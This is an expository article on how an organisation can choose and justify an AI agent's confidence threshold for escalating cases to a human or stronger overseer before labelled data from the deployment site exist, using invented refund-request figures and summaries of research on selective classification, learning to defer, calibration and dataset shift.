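# Validating an AI agent's escalation threshold before expert or deployment data exist

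## The decision to hand over control, and the data missing before launch

An AI agent acts on cases that a person would otherwise decide, such as loan applications or reported posts. An organisation can use an escalation threshold to limit which cases the agent acts on alone. A program gives each action the agent proposes a confidence score, which should be higher when the action is more likely to be right, and compares the score with a fixed cut-off. If the score is at or above the cut-off, the agent acts alone, and the case becomes one of its handled cases. If the score is below the cut-off, the agent escalates, handing the case, or control of a longer task, to an overseer.

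The overseer may be a person or a stronger AI system. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior language model works through a query step by step. As it works, an algorithm updates a belief, expressed as a probability, from signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. When that belief drops below the threshold for the step, a senior model takes over and receives a written summary of the work so far.

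Most published thresholds come from labelled cases. A label is the correct answer for a case, or a verdict on whether the agent's action was right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation in which a language model classifies posts and human reviewers handle the doubtful ones. They trained a small second model on labelled posts to predict whether the first model's classification was correct. They tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on a held-out fifth of the training data and kept the one with the lowest combined cost of missed errors and human review. They could also price human review from reviewers' time and hourly pay.

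Before an agent starts in a new workplace, there are often no labelled cases from that workplace and no observations of the overseer taking over from the agent. Whether the designer can still choose a sound escalation threshold, and vouch for it, depends on what they can learn from the data they do have.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to Chow, who wrote about it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, and it rejects as few inputs as possible for any given error rate. The 1970 paper also showed that the error rate follows directly from the reject function, the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. But El-Yaniv and Wiener point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010)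 that Chow's analysis covers the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known. Nobody launching an agent knows them, so counting rejections can't replace labels for measuring the agent's errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener called the reject option selective classification and studied what a system can learn from a finite labelled sample when the probabilities are unknown. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to deep networks. The paper's image classifier classified about 93.5% of validation images correctly. When it declined the least confident 21% (approximately) of the test images, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%.

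### Three rates from one threshold

In an invented example, a retailer's agent decides refund requests, and the retailer has 1,000 past requests with the correct decision recorded for each. These requests fall into four bands by confidence score.

| Band (invented data) | Labelled cases | Agent correct | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest scores) | 500 | 490 (98%) | 10 |
| B | 250 | 225 (90%) | 25 |
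| C | 150 | 114 (76%) | 36 |
| D (lowest scores) | 100 | 51 (51%) | 49 |

Without escalation, the agent is right on 880 of the 1,000 cases, or 88%. If the threshold is set at the lower edge of band B, the agent handles A and B and escalates the rest. The escalation rate, the share of all cases that go to the overseer, is then 25%. Selective risk, the error rate among handled cases, is 35 out of 750, or 4.7%. The joint error rate, the share of all cases that the agent handles and gets wrong, is 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%. The joint error rate always equals selective risk multiplied by the share of cases handled.

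| Agent handles (invented data) | Escalation rate | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| A and B | 25% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| A, B and C | 10% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| All cases | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Raising the threshold reduces errors but requires more reviews. In an extreme case, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that for linear classifiers, there are distributions on which any system that must guarantee zero errors has to reject every input, even though a perfect classifier exists.

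The two error rates can also move in opposite directions. Raising the threshold only removes cases from the handled set, so the joint error rate cannot rise. Selective risk falls only if the removed cases had a higher error rate than those that remain, which depends on how well the score ranks cases. Suppose band B held 2 wrong decisions instead of 25. Escalating it would cut the joint error rate from 1.2% to 1.0% but raise selective risk from 1.6% to 2.0%.

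The relevant error rate depends on whether the concern is a single accepted case or the whole system. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, for whom the selective risk matters. Evaluating the whole system requires the joint error rate, which the paper calls generalized risk. This is the chance that any incoming case ends in a silent failure, an error that no overseer sees. The joint rate can be low simply because the agent handles few requests. An agent that handled 100 of the 1,000 requests and got 35 wrong would match the 3.5% above, with a selective risk of 35%. The choice of rate also affects which confidence scores rank best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence and averaged over all thresholds, switching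 from selective to generalized risk changed the rankings substantially on five of six data sets.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares two standard ways to turn these rates into a target. The first sets a limit on selective risk and escalates as few cases as that limit allows. With a limit of 5%, the refund agent handles bands A and B. The second fixes the share of cases the agent must handle and minimizes selective risk. If the review team can take only 100 of every 1,000 requests, the agent must also handle band C, which brings selective risk to 7.9%. A third method sets the threshold by comparing the cost of a wrong action with the cost of a review. In the invented example, these are 8 units and 1 unit, and they are enough to determine the threshold, provided the score is a reliable probability.

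### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it equals the actual frequency of correct decisions, so that nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are right. Calibration requires more than good ranking. If the refund agent had scored every request in band D at 0.80, the band would still correctly rank lowest, but a reader would expect 80 correct decisions in 100 when only 51 were correct.

If the designer has labeled cases, a confidence score only has to rank them well to be useful for setting the threshold. The designer sorts the cases by score and counts the errors in each band, so the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise require only that a confidence score order cases coherently. Without labels, the designer can't count errors, and the score's face value is often the only estimate of accuracy, so the score has to be calibrated.

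Language models often overestimate their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and judgements of toxic comments, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of model and condition. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an average estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan applications to 27 points too high on one group of comments, and a check of the average alone would have missed these errors. The paper concludes that organisations should measure a model's escalation behaviour before deployment. This is sound advice, but the paper's own measurements relied on data sets that already included the answers.

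### Source data, target data and shift

Source data are labelled cases from training or testing before launch. Target data are cases from the place of use, labelled or not. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice as evaluating on a separate test set and assuming that it represents the environment in which the model will work. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) likewise notes that most evaluations of selective classification assume no difference between training and test data.

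*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls a difference between the two distributions dataset shift, and divides it into types by what changes and what stays fixed. Below, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct answer for a given input, P(y|x), does not. The refund agent moves to a shop that sells more electronics under the same refund rules.
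- Label shift, also called prior probability shift: the mix of correct answers, P(y), changes while the inputs typical of each answer, P(x|y), do not. Fraudulent requests become twice as common but look just as they did before.
- Concept shift: the correct answer for a given input changes. The shop shortens its return window from 60 days to 30, and a request made on day 45 that used to merit a refund no longer does.

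Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie covariate shift to problems where the input causally determines the answer, and label shift to problems where the answer produces the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating case of label shift. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. A real launch may bring several changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left aside the cases where both the mix of inputs and the answers change, partly because they considered them impossible to solve at the time.

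Shift can also make the score unreliable. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to decline a case: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A score taken from an ordinary classifier's output reflects ambiguity but carries little information about novelty. A type of refund request that is new to the agent can therefore fall in band A.

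### Two gaps, and two tasks

Target labels would show how often the agent errs in the new setting, but not how often the overseer does. The three rates above also leave out the overseer's mistakes. If the refund team got 10% of its 250 escalated requests wrong, that would add 25 errors to the agent's 35, and 6% of all customers would receive a wrong decision. The team's record on ordinary requests is a poor guide to its error rate on escalated ones, because the agent escalates the hard requests. The burden of each review, set at 1 unit, is also an assumption until someone times the reviews.

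The second gap is easy to overlook when an expert's decisions serve as the labels. In the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the human's recorded preference is the correct answer, so a human overseer is right by definition. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), both gaps remain because the agent must learn when to yield control without access to the expert or to the tasks it will face at test time.

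Choosing a threshold is also different from certifying one. A threshold can be chosen by a cost calculation or a guess. Certifying it means stating, with a given confidence and under stated assumptions, that an error rate stays below a limit. In the standard form, given by Geifman and El-Yaniv, the selective risk stays at or below the desired level except with a small probability δ over the random draw of the labelled sample. This assumes that the labelled cases are drawn independently from the same distribution the agent will meet.

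In the invented example, handling A and B gives 35 errors in 750 cases, a measured selective risk of 4.7%, which is under the 5% limit. But an agent whose true selective risk was exactly 5% would make 35 or fewer errors in 750 cases more than a third of the time. The sample therefore supports the choice but doesn't establish that the true risk is below 5%, even if deployment cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

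### Three states of information

With only source data, the retailer can compute everything in the two tables above but nothing about the new shop. Any statement about errors at the new shop requires assuming that it resembles the old one or differs from it in some specified way.

In the next state, the retailer has target inputs but no labels. Suppose it collects 1,000 refund requests from the new shop and scores them without letting the agent act. In the invented data, 300, 250, 250 and 200 requests fall into bands A to D, compared with 500, 250, 150 and 100 of the source cases. Even without labels, the retailer can calculate that the threshold that escalated 25% of source cases would escalate 45% of these, so a review team sized for 250 requests in 1,000 would receive 450. It cannot determine the error rates from the inputs alone. Unsupervised accuracy estimation methods try to estimate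 a model's accuracy on target data without target labels, but the same inputs are compatible with many different sets of correct answers, and the data alone cannot show which set is right. Tasche (2023) notes the same problem in the related task of estimating how common each class is.

In the third state the retailer has a few target labels. The useful ones are audit labels, which it buys for a random sample of target cases to measure errors. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the true selective risk is 5%, a random sample of 100 handled cases will show about 5 errors, give or take 2, which is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 6%. Random sampling matters as much as sample size. Once the agent is at work, the overseer's decisions provide labels at no extra charge, but only for escalated cases, and the agent's silent failures are all among the cases it didn't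 escalate.

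## Setting a first threshold from the costs of errors and of review

If the retailer treats the confidence score as a probability, it can use the costs of errors and reviews to set a provisional threshold for the new shop before buying any audit labels.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision on a request is right. In the invented example a wrong decision costs 8 units, so letting the agent act alone costs 8 × (1 − p) on average. Sending the request to an overseer who never errs costs 1 unit, whatever p is. Escalation is cheaper when 8 × (1 − p) exceeds 1, which happens when p is below 0.875. In general:

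escalate when p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

This is Chow's rule, with the cost of a rejection expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. The retailer can check it against the 1,000 source cases by adding up what each choice would have cost.

| Agent handles (invented data) | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80 | 500 | 580 |
| A and B | 280 | 250 | 530 |
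| A, B and C | 568 | 100 | 668 |
| All cases | 960 | 0 | 960 |

The agent is right on 90% of band B and 76% of band C. The threshold of 0.875 falls between these rates, and having the agent handle only bands A and B costs the least.

The cost and probability estimates can both be rough. Band B stays with the agent as long as an error costs no more than 10 reviews, and band C goes to the overseer as long as an error costs more than about 4.2 reviews, so any ratio in between leads to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that costs 0.2 times as much as an error. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same action because both are above 0.8.

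Scores on the wrong side of the threshold cost money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the score has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount in the opposite direction, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias. If the refund agent's scores were all 0.12 too high, requests in band C would score 0.88, the agent would handle them, and the total cost would be 668 instead of 530. If the scores were all 0.03 too low, band B would go to the overseer and the total cost would be 580. Without labels from the new shop, the retailer can't tell whether its scores have either bias.

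Errors also differ in cost. A shop rarely loses the same amount by refusing an honest customer as by paying a fraudulent claim. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give an example with a classifier that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. For illustration, they set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times. With a perfect reviewer, the cost rule then sends a prediction of "safe" to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance exceeds 33%.

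A 1% risk is hard to estimate from a small sample. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict a classifier's errors from six kinds of signal, using 1,195 days of data. The classifier had been wrong on about 8% of those days. The second model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for a rule based on confidence alone. Across 12 other classifiers, each approach did better about half the time. A designer choosing a first threshold therefore has little reason to prefer an elaborate risk score over a calibrated confidence score. Neither score is safe to use at a new site without checking it there. When Yu and colleagues applied the classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the confidence rule escalated only 8% to 36% of them.

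### When the overseer also makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer decides a share e of the escalated requests wrongly, and that these errors cost the same 8 units. Escalating a request now costs 1 + 8e, and the threshold becomes:

escalate when p < 1 − (review cost / error cost) − e

When the overseer's error rate e is 12%, the threshold drops from 0.875 to 0.755, just below the agent's 76% accuracy on band C. If the agent handles bands A and B and escalates the rest, the total cost is now 770 units: 280 for the agent's errors, 250 for the reviews and 240 for the overseer's 30 errors. If the agent also handles band C, the total is 764. Reviewing band C would still cut the errors there from 36 to 18, but 18 fewer errors save only 144 units, while the 150 reviews cost 150.

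This calculation also shows that even a rough measurement of the overseer's error rate, e, would rule out the expensive mistakes. Band C should go to the overseer if e is below 11.5%, and band D if e is below 36.5%. For band C, the wrong choice costs 12 units for each percentage point between e and 11.5%, so a wrong guess costs little when e is close to 11.5%. If the overseer never erred and the agent handled band C anyway, the mistake would cost 138 units.

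Yu and colleagues give a simpler condition for when only accuracy matters. Escalating a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. In the river study, the high penalty for missing a warm day led to so much escalation that the classifier was already right on 93% of the days sent for review. A reviewer with 90% accuracy therefore made the combined system less accurate than the classifier alone.

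### Learning to defer

The formula above uses the same e for every request, but real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and an agent may be uncertain about the cases its reviewer handles worst. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate this with a model that often misses melanomas without pigment and passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They named their approach learning to defer, and showed that the older reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

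Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to fit such a rule from data. If reviews are free, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about an input. A review cost shifts the comparison in the model's favour, as in the refund example. Their method adds one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. Training on each example raises the output for the correct answer, and also raises the "defer" output if the expert got that example right. Each training example therefore needs an input, the correct answer and the expert's decision.

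The expert's decisions don't have to cover all the data. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had expert decisions for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict which images the expert would get wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% when every image went to the simulated expert and 95.1% for a method that modelled the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately.

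Without expert decisions, the designer cannot fit e as a function of the input. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to share patterns of error. The retailer could borrow records from its other review teams or use a simulated overseer. If it can do neither, it can assume a constant e and check, as above, how far off the assumption could be before the choice of bands changes.

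Another option is to launch cautiously and learn from the reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts cases by confidence level and assumes each level has the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. That estimate starts at zero, so the agent begins by escalating nearly everything. The algorithm is this cautious because only escalated cases get labels. If a few lucky results led the agent to start handling a level too soon, it would stop getting the labels that could correct the mistake.

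The caution requires many expert reviews, though. Suppose the retailer applies the algorithm's formula to a planned 10,000 requests, with no backlog and the accuracies of the invented example. Band A needs about 150 reviews before the agent may act on it. Band B needs about 3,800 because its accuracy is so close to the threshold, which is more than the 2,500 requests that would fall in that band. The algorithm also assumes that experts are always right, so using it would never show the overseer's error rate.

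### Reviewers who are few, and who tire

The cost rule may select more cases than a review team can handle. Yu and colleagues show that a team with a fixed capacity should take the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the expected cost of leaving a case to the model minus the expected cost of reviewing it. With a perfect overseer, reviewing a request saves an average of 2.92 units in band D and 0.92 in band C, but loses 0.2 in band B. At the new shop, 200 of 1,000 requests fall in band D and 250 in band C, so a team with room for 250 would take all of band D and only 50 requests from band C.

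Saketos and colleagues account for the queue when setting the threshold by replacing the review cost with the marginal cost of one more escalation, which includes the extra waiting it causes for later cases. If a backlog added 1 unit to that cost, the refund threshold would fall from 0.875 to 0.75 and the agent would handle band C until the queue cleared. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, similarly criticise fixed thresholds because the flow of posts and the number of reviewers fluctuate. A fixed cut-off therefore overloads the team at busy times and leaves avoidable errors unreviewed at quiet times.

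Workload can also raise the overseer's error rate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists (Alshabibi and colleagues, 2020) in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises errors of omission by 25%.

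People who supervise AI agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. The website Hyrax reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, and that the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

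If errors rise with workload, the threshold affects the overseer's error rate, e, so a rate measured at one workload may be wrong at another. Suppose the refund team gets 6% of requests wrong when it reviews 100 of them and 12% wrong when it reviews 250. A retailer that measured the team on 100 requests would use 6% and expect to pay 650 units if the agent handles bands A and B, against 716 if it handles A, B and C, so it would escalate band C. The larger workload would then raise the error rate to 12% and the cost to 770, more than the 716 for letting the agent handle band C, because the team would also make more mistakes on band D.

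Two recent methods adjust the escalation decision as the overseer tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the overseer's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already reviewed. In one of its curves, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% during a warm-up and then falls towards 50%. Mou and colleagues feed the overseer's recent record of right and wrong decisions into the rule, so that it can follow changes of any shape. Both groups tested their methods on simulated reviewers. Before launch the retailer has no recent record, so it would have to assume a fatigue curve as well as an error rate.

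### The thresholds language models already have

A language model that decides whether to act or escalate has a threshold even if nobody chose one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implicit threshold in their eight models, using human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model first predicted the human's decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. Along with the case, the model received a signal about accuracy, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied the accuracy in the signal and fitted a line to the escalation rates. They defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

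These thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value over 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, and two Qwen3.5 models had thresholds of 56% and 81%. On the refund requests, where the right threshold is 87.5%, a model that strictly applied a 53% threshold would escalate only band D and cost 668 units, while one that applied 91% would escalate everything except band A and cost 580.

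The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Four were overconfident in at least three quarters of their conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs. Higher confidence did not reliably mean less escalation. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the eight models, yet escalated more readily than almost any other. Correcting only the threshold or only the confidence would leave the other error in place.

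DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
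| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs helped only when the model could also reason at length before answering. Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained it on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model chose the option with the lower expected cost in at least 98% of cases on all four data sets, including the film data, which the researchers had left out of the training.

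This success depended on the signal. When the researchers removed it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and applied correct arithmetic to it. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. The training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its accuracy. The signals came from decision trees trained on labelled human decisions from the same data sets, and a new deployment has no such labels. Before launch, the designer would have to replace the signal with an estimate of accuracy on unlabelled cases. The study also covered only yes-or-no decisions with known, fixed costs.

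### Whether handing over helps

Even a perfect estimate of the agent's accuracy can lead to poor escalation decisions. Suppose, in the invented example, that the overseer's 12% error rate on band C is an average over two kinds of request. On 75 of them, the overseer can phone the courier and is always right. On the other 75, no further information is available, and the overseer errs 24% of the time, just as the agent does. All 150 requests have a score of 0.76, so the cost rule treats them alike and leaves them all to the agent, at a cost of 288 units. Escalating only the 75 that a phone call can settle would cost 219 units.

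Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied this problem in agents that do long tasks. They define the value of an intervention as the expected outcome after intervening minus the expected outcome if the agent continues, with costs included. A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. To measure both outcomes, they replayed an agent to a chosen point in a task and ran each alternative from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Most of their evidence comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands.

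Where the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best action 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The two kinds of case were mixed throughout the range, so no cut-off could separate them. Recalibration didn't help, because it changes the scores without changing the order of the cases. In one test it cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged.

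Training the monitor to predict the outcome of an intervention, instead of the agent's failure, did help. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues made this change and kept the inputs, the type of model and the procedure for choosing thresholds fixed, regret (the average shortfall against the best action available at each point) fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The advantage persisted on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the overseer. A controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

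The size of the benefit depends on the overseer. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, and on one of them the gain was not clearly different from zero. The large gains come mainly from ALFWorld, where the expert could correct many failing runs.

Intervening can also spoil work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that predicted agents' failures very accurately and either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. Even with the least harmful version, one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to 38.5%. Interventions raise the success rate only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins.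 In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82%. The actual rate was 89%, and the largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points. If an overseer with error rate e decides each refund request afresh, r is 1 − e and d is e. The condition reduces to an agent error rate above e, which is the cost rule without the cost of review.

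*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts for each. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly recommends that limited review budgets be allocated by both the chance of an error and whether a review can help.

All of this requires seeing the overseer, or a substitute, act on the same cases as the agent. Zhang, Wan and colleagues could do this because their environments can be replayed. Refund decisions are one-off, so the retailer could instead ask its review team to decide the 250 past requests in bands C and D again, without seeing the recorded answers. This would give a first estimate of e for each band, though the team might do better in a test at a quiet time than with a full queue.

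## What can be known without labels from the place of use

The retailer can use 1,000 scored but unlabelled requests from the new shop to estimate the review workload at its provisional threshold, the lower edge of band B. Estimating the agent's error rate from these requests requires further assumptions.

### The review workload

The retailer needs only the scores to count escalations at each threshold. If the 1,000 requests are a random sample, it can also put a confidence interval around each escalation rate.

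| Agent handles (invented data) | Escalation rate, source data | Escalation rate, new shop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 70% (67% to 73%) |
| A and B | 25% | 45% (42% to 48%) |
| A, B and C | 10% | 20% (18% to 22%) |

At the provisional threshold, the team should plan for between 420 and 480 reviews per 1,000 requests. This range covers only sampling error, so requests collected in the weeks after Christmas could still be a poor guide to the workload in June.

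### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the new shop is in one of two possible worlds. In world 1, the agent is as accurate in each band as it was on the source data. In world 2, it is right on only 80% of band B, perhaps because the new shop doesn't refund opened electronics and the agent hasn't been given that rule. The requests, scores and proposed decisions are the same in both.

| If the agent handles A and B (invented data) | World 1 | World 2 |
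|---|---|---|
| Errors in band A (300 requests) | 6 | 6 |
| Errors in band B (250 requests) | 25 | 50 |
| Selective risk | 31/550 (5.6%) | 56/550 (10.2%) |
| Joint error rate | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Cost of band B's errors | 200 | 400 |
| Cost of reviewing band B instead | 250 | 250 |

Under the cost rule, with an overseer who never errs, the agent should handle band B in world 1 and escalate it in world 2. Any procedure that uses only source labels and target inputs will choose the same threshold in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

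Some decisions are the same despite this uncertainty. For example, a retailer with a 5% limit on selective risk would escalate band B in both worlds. Even in world 1, selective risk is higher than the 4.7% on source data, because a smaller share of the handled requests comes from band A.

More unlabelled requests would not help the retailer tell world 1 from world 2, because they would also arrive without their correct decisions. With 100,000 of them, the retailer would know the escalation rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but not which decisions were wrong. An audit that labelled 100 requests from band B would help, because it would find about 10 errors in world 1 and about 20 in world 2.

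Without labels, the retailer has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Escalating band B in world 1 wastes 50 units, and handling it in world 2 wastes 150. Escalating is therefore the better choice if the chance of world 2 is above 25%. The retailer would have to estimate that chance from what it knows about the shop, for instance by reading the shop's refund policy.

### Why no method can avoid the problem

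Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the designer knows the exact source distribution of inputs and answers, and the exact target distribution of inputs. Even then, the designer can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, uniquely determines the target P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input.

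If the observable data leave only one possibility for how likely each answer is to be correct on each input, a classifier's error rate can be calculated. If two possibilities remain, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier whose error rate differs between them. For yes-or-no answers, it outputs "no" wherever "yes" is more likely to be correct under the first possibility than under the second, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. The classifier therefore makes more errors under the first possibility, although the observable data are the same under both.

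The proposition concerns methods that must work for any classifier. For a particular agent, the differences between two possibilities could cancel out, giving the same error rate. They don't cancel in the refund example, where the selective risk is 5.6% under one possibility and 10.2% under the other. A corollary is that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues accept that this includes their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which estimates accuracy from the share of cases with confidence above a cut-off.

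A designer can still ask for a rule that is safe in every possible world, but such a rule has a drawback. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this drawback for classifiers that return a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. For each class of case, the list must include the right answer at least a set percentage of the time, such as 90%.

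The proof also uses two worlds with identical inputs. Suppose that 30% of inputs lie in a region R, where every case belongs to class c in one world and none does in the other. In both worlds, a further 10% of all cases lie outside R and belong to class c. A rule without target labels produces the same lists in both worlds. To list c for 90% of the class c cases in the world where they fill R, the rule must list c for at least 87% of the inputs in R. In the other world, all of those entries are useless, and they lengthen the average list by at least 0.26 answers. For the refund agent, the equivalent is the 250 unnecessary reviews of band B in world 1.

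Han and colleagues also used source labels to set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time. On corrupted images, this raised the rate for the worst class from 39% with a single shared threshold to 67%. On recordings of human actions from a different data set and sensor, it made almost no difference. The lists contained the right answer only about half the time, and almost never for the worst class. The source thresholds did not indicate in advance which result to expect. These experiments show that the failure the theorem describes can occur with ordinary models and data.

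### Reweighting under covariate shift

The retailer can get an answer by assuming covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of inputs has changed. It then weights each source case by how much more common its input is at the new shop:

target error rate = average over source cases of [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] × error

where "error" is 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right. For selective risk, the retailer counts only errors on handled cases and divides by the share of cases handled at the new shop.

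A request's band can replace its full input. Band A holds 300 of the new requests and 500 of the old ones, so its weight is 0.6, and band B's weight is 1. The 10 source errors in band A count as 6 and the 25 in band B count as 25, which gives 31 errors in 550 handled requests, as in world 1. Garg and colleagues show that such a summary can replace the input if it keeps everything relevant to the answer. Constant agent accuracy in each band is enough to estimate the error rate alone.

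Covariate shift in the requests themselves doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that 100 of the 250 source requests in band B were for electronics, with 20 errors, and the other 150 had 5 errors. If every band B request at the new shop is for electronics, the agent will be right on only 80% of them, although the correct decision for any given request is unchanged. Weighting by band alone would miss this, but weighting by product as well would account for it, because each past electronics request in band B would count 2.5 times and the 20 errors would become 50. The estimate for band B would then use only 100 past cases instead of 250, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

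Adding more detail eventually leaves too few past cases to compare with. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example. Inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Source cases occupy the odd points and all have the answer 0, while target cases occupy the even points and all have the answer 1. No input appears in both sets, so no input changes its answer between them, and covariate shift holds. When the points are close together, the two sets of inputs are almost identical by the paper's measure of distance. Yet the best rule on the source data is wrong on nearly every target case. This would still be true if each distribution included a tiny share of the other's points.

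Refund requests written in customers' own words almost never repeat exactly, so assuming covariate shift in the raw text helps very little. It is more useful to assume that accuracy carries over within some coarser group, such as requests in the same band and for the same product type, and that the source data contain enough cases from each group. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn a good classifier just because covariate shift holds and the inputs are similar in both places. Covariate shift and the existence of one simple rule that works well in both places are not enough either.

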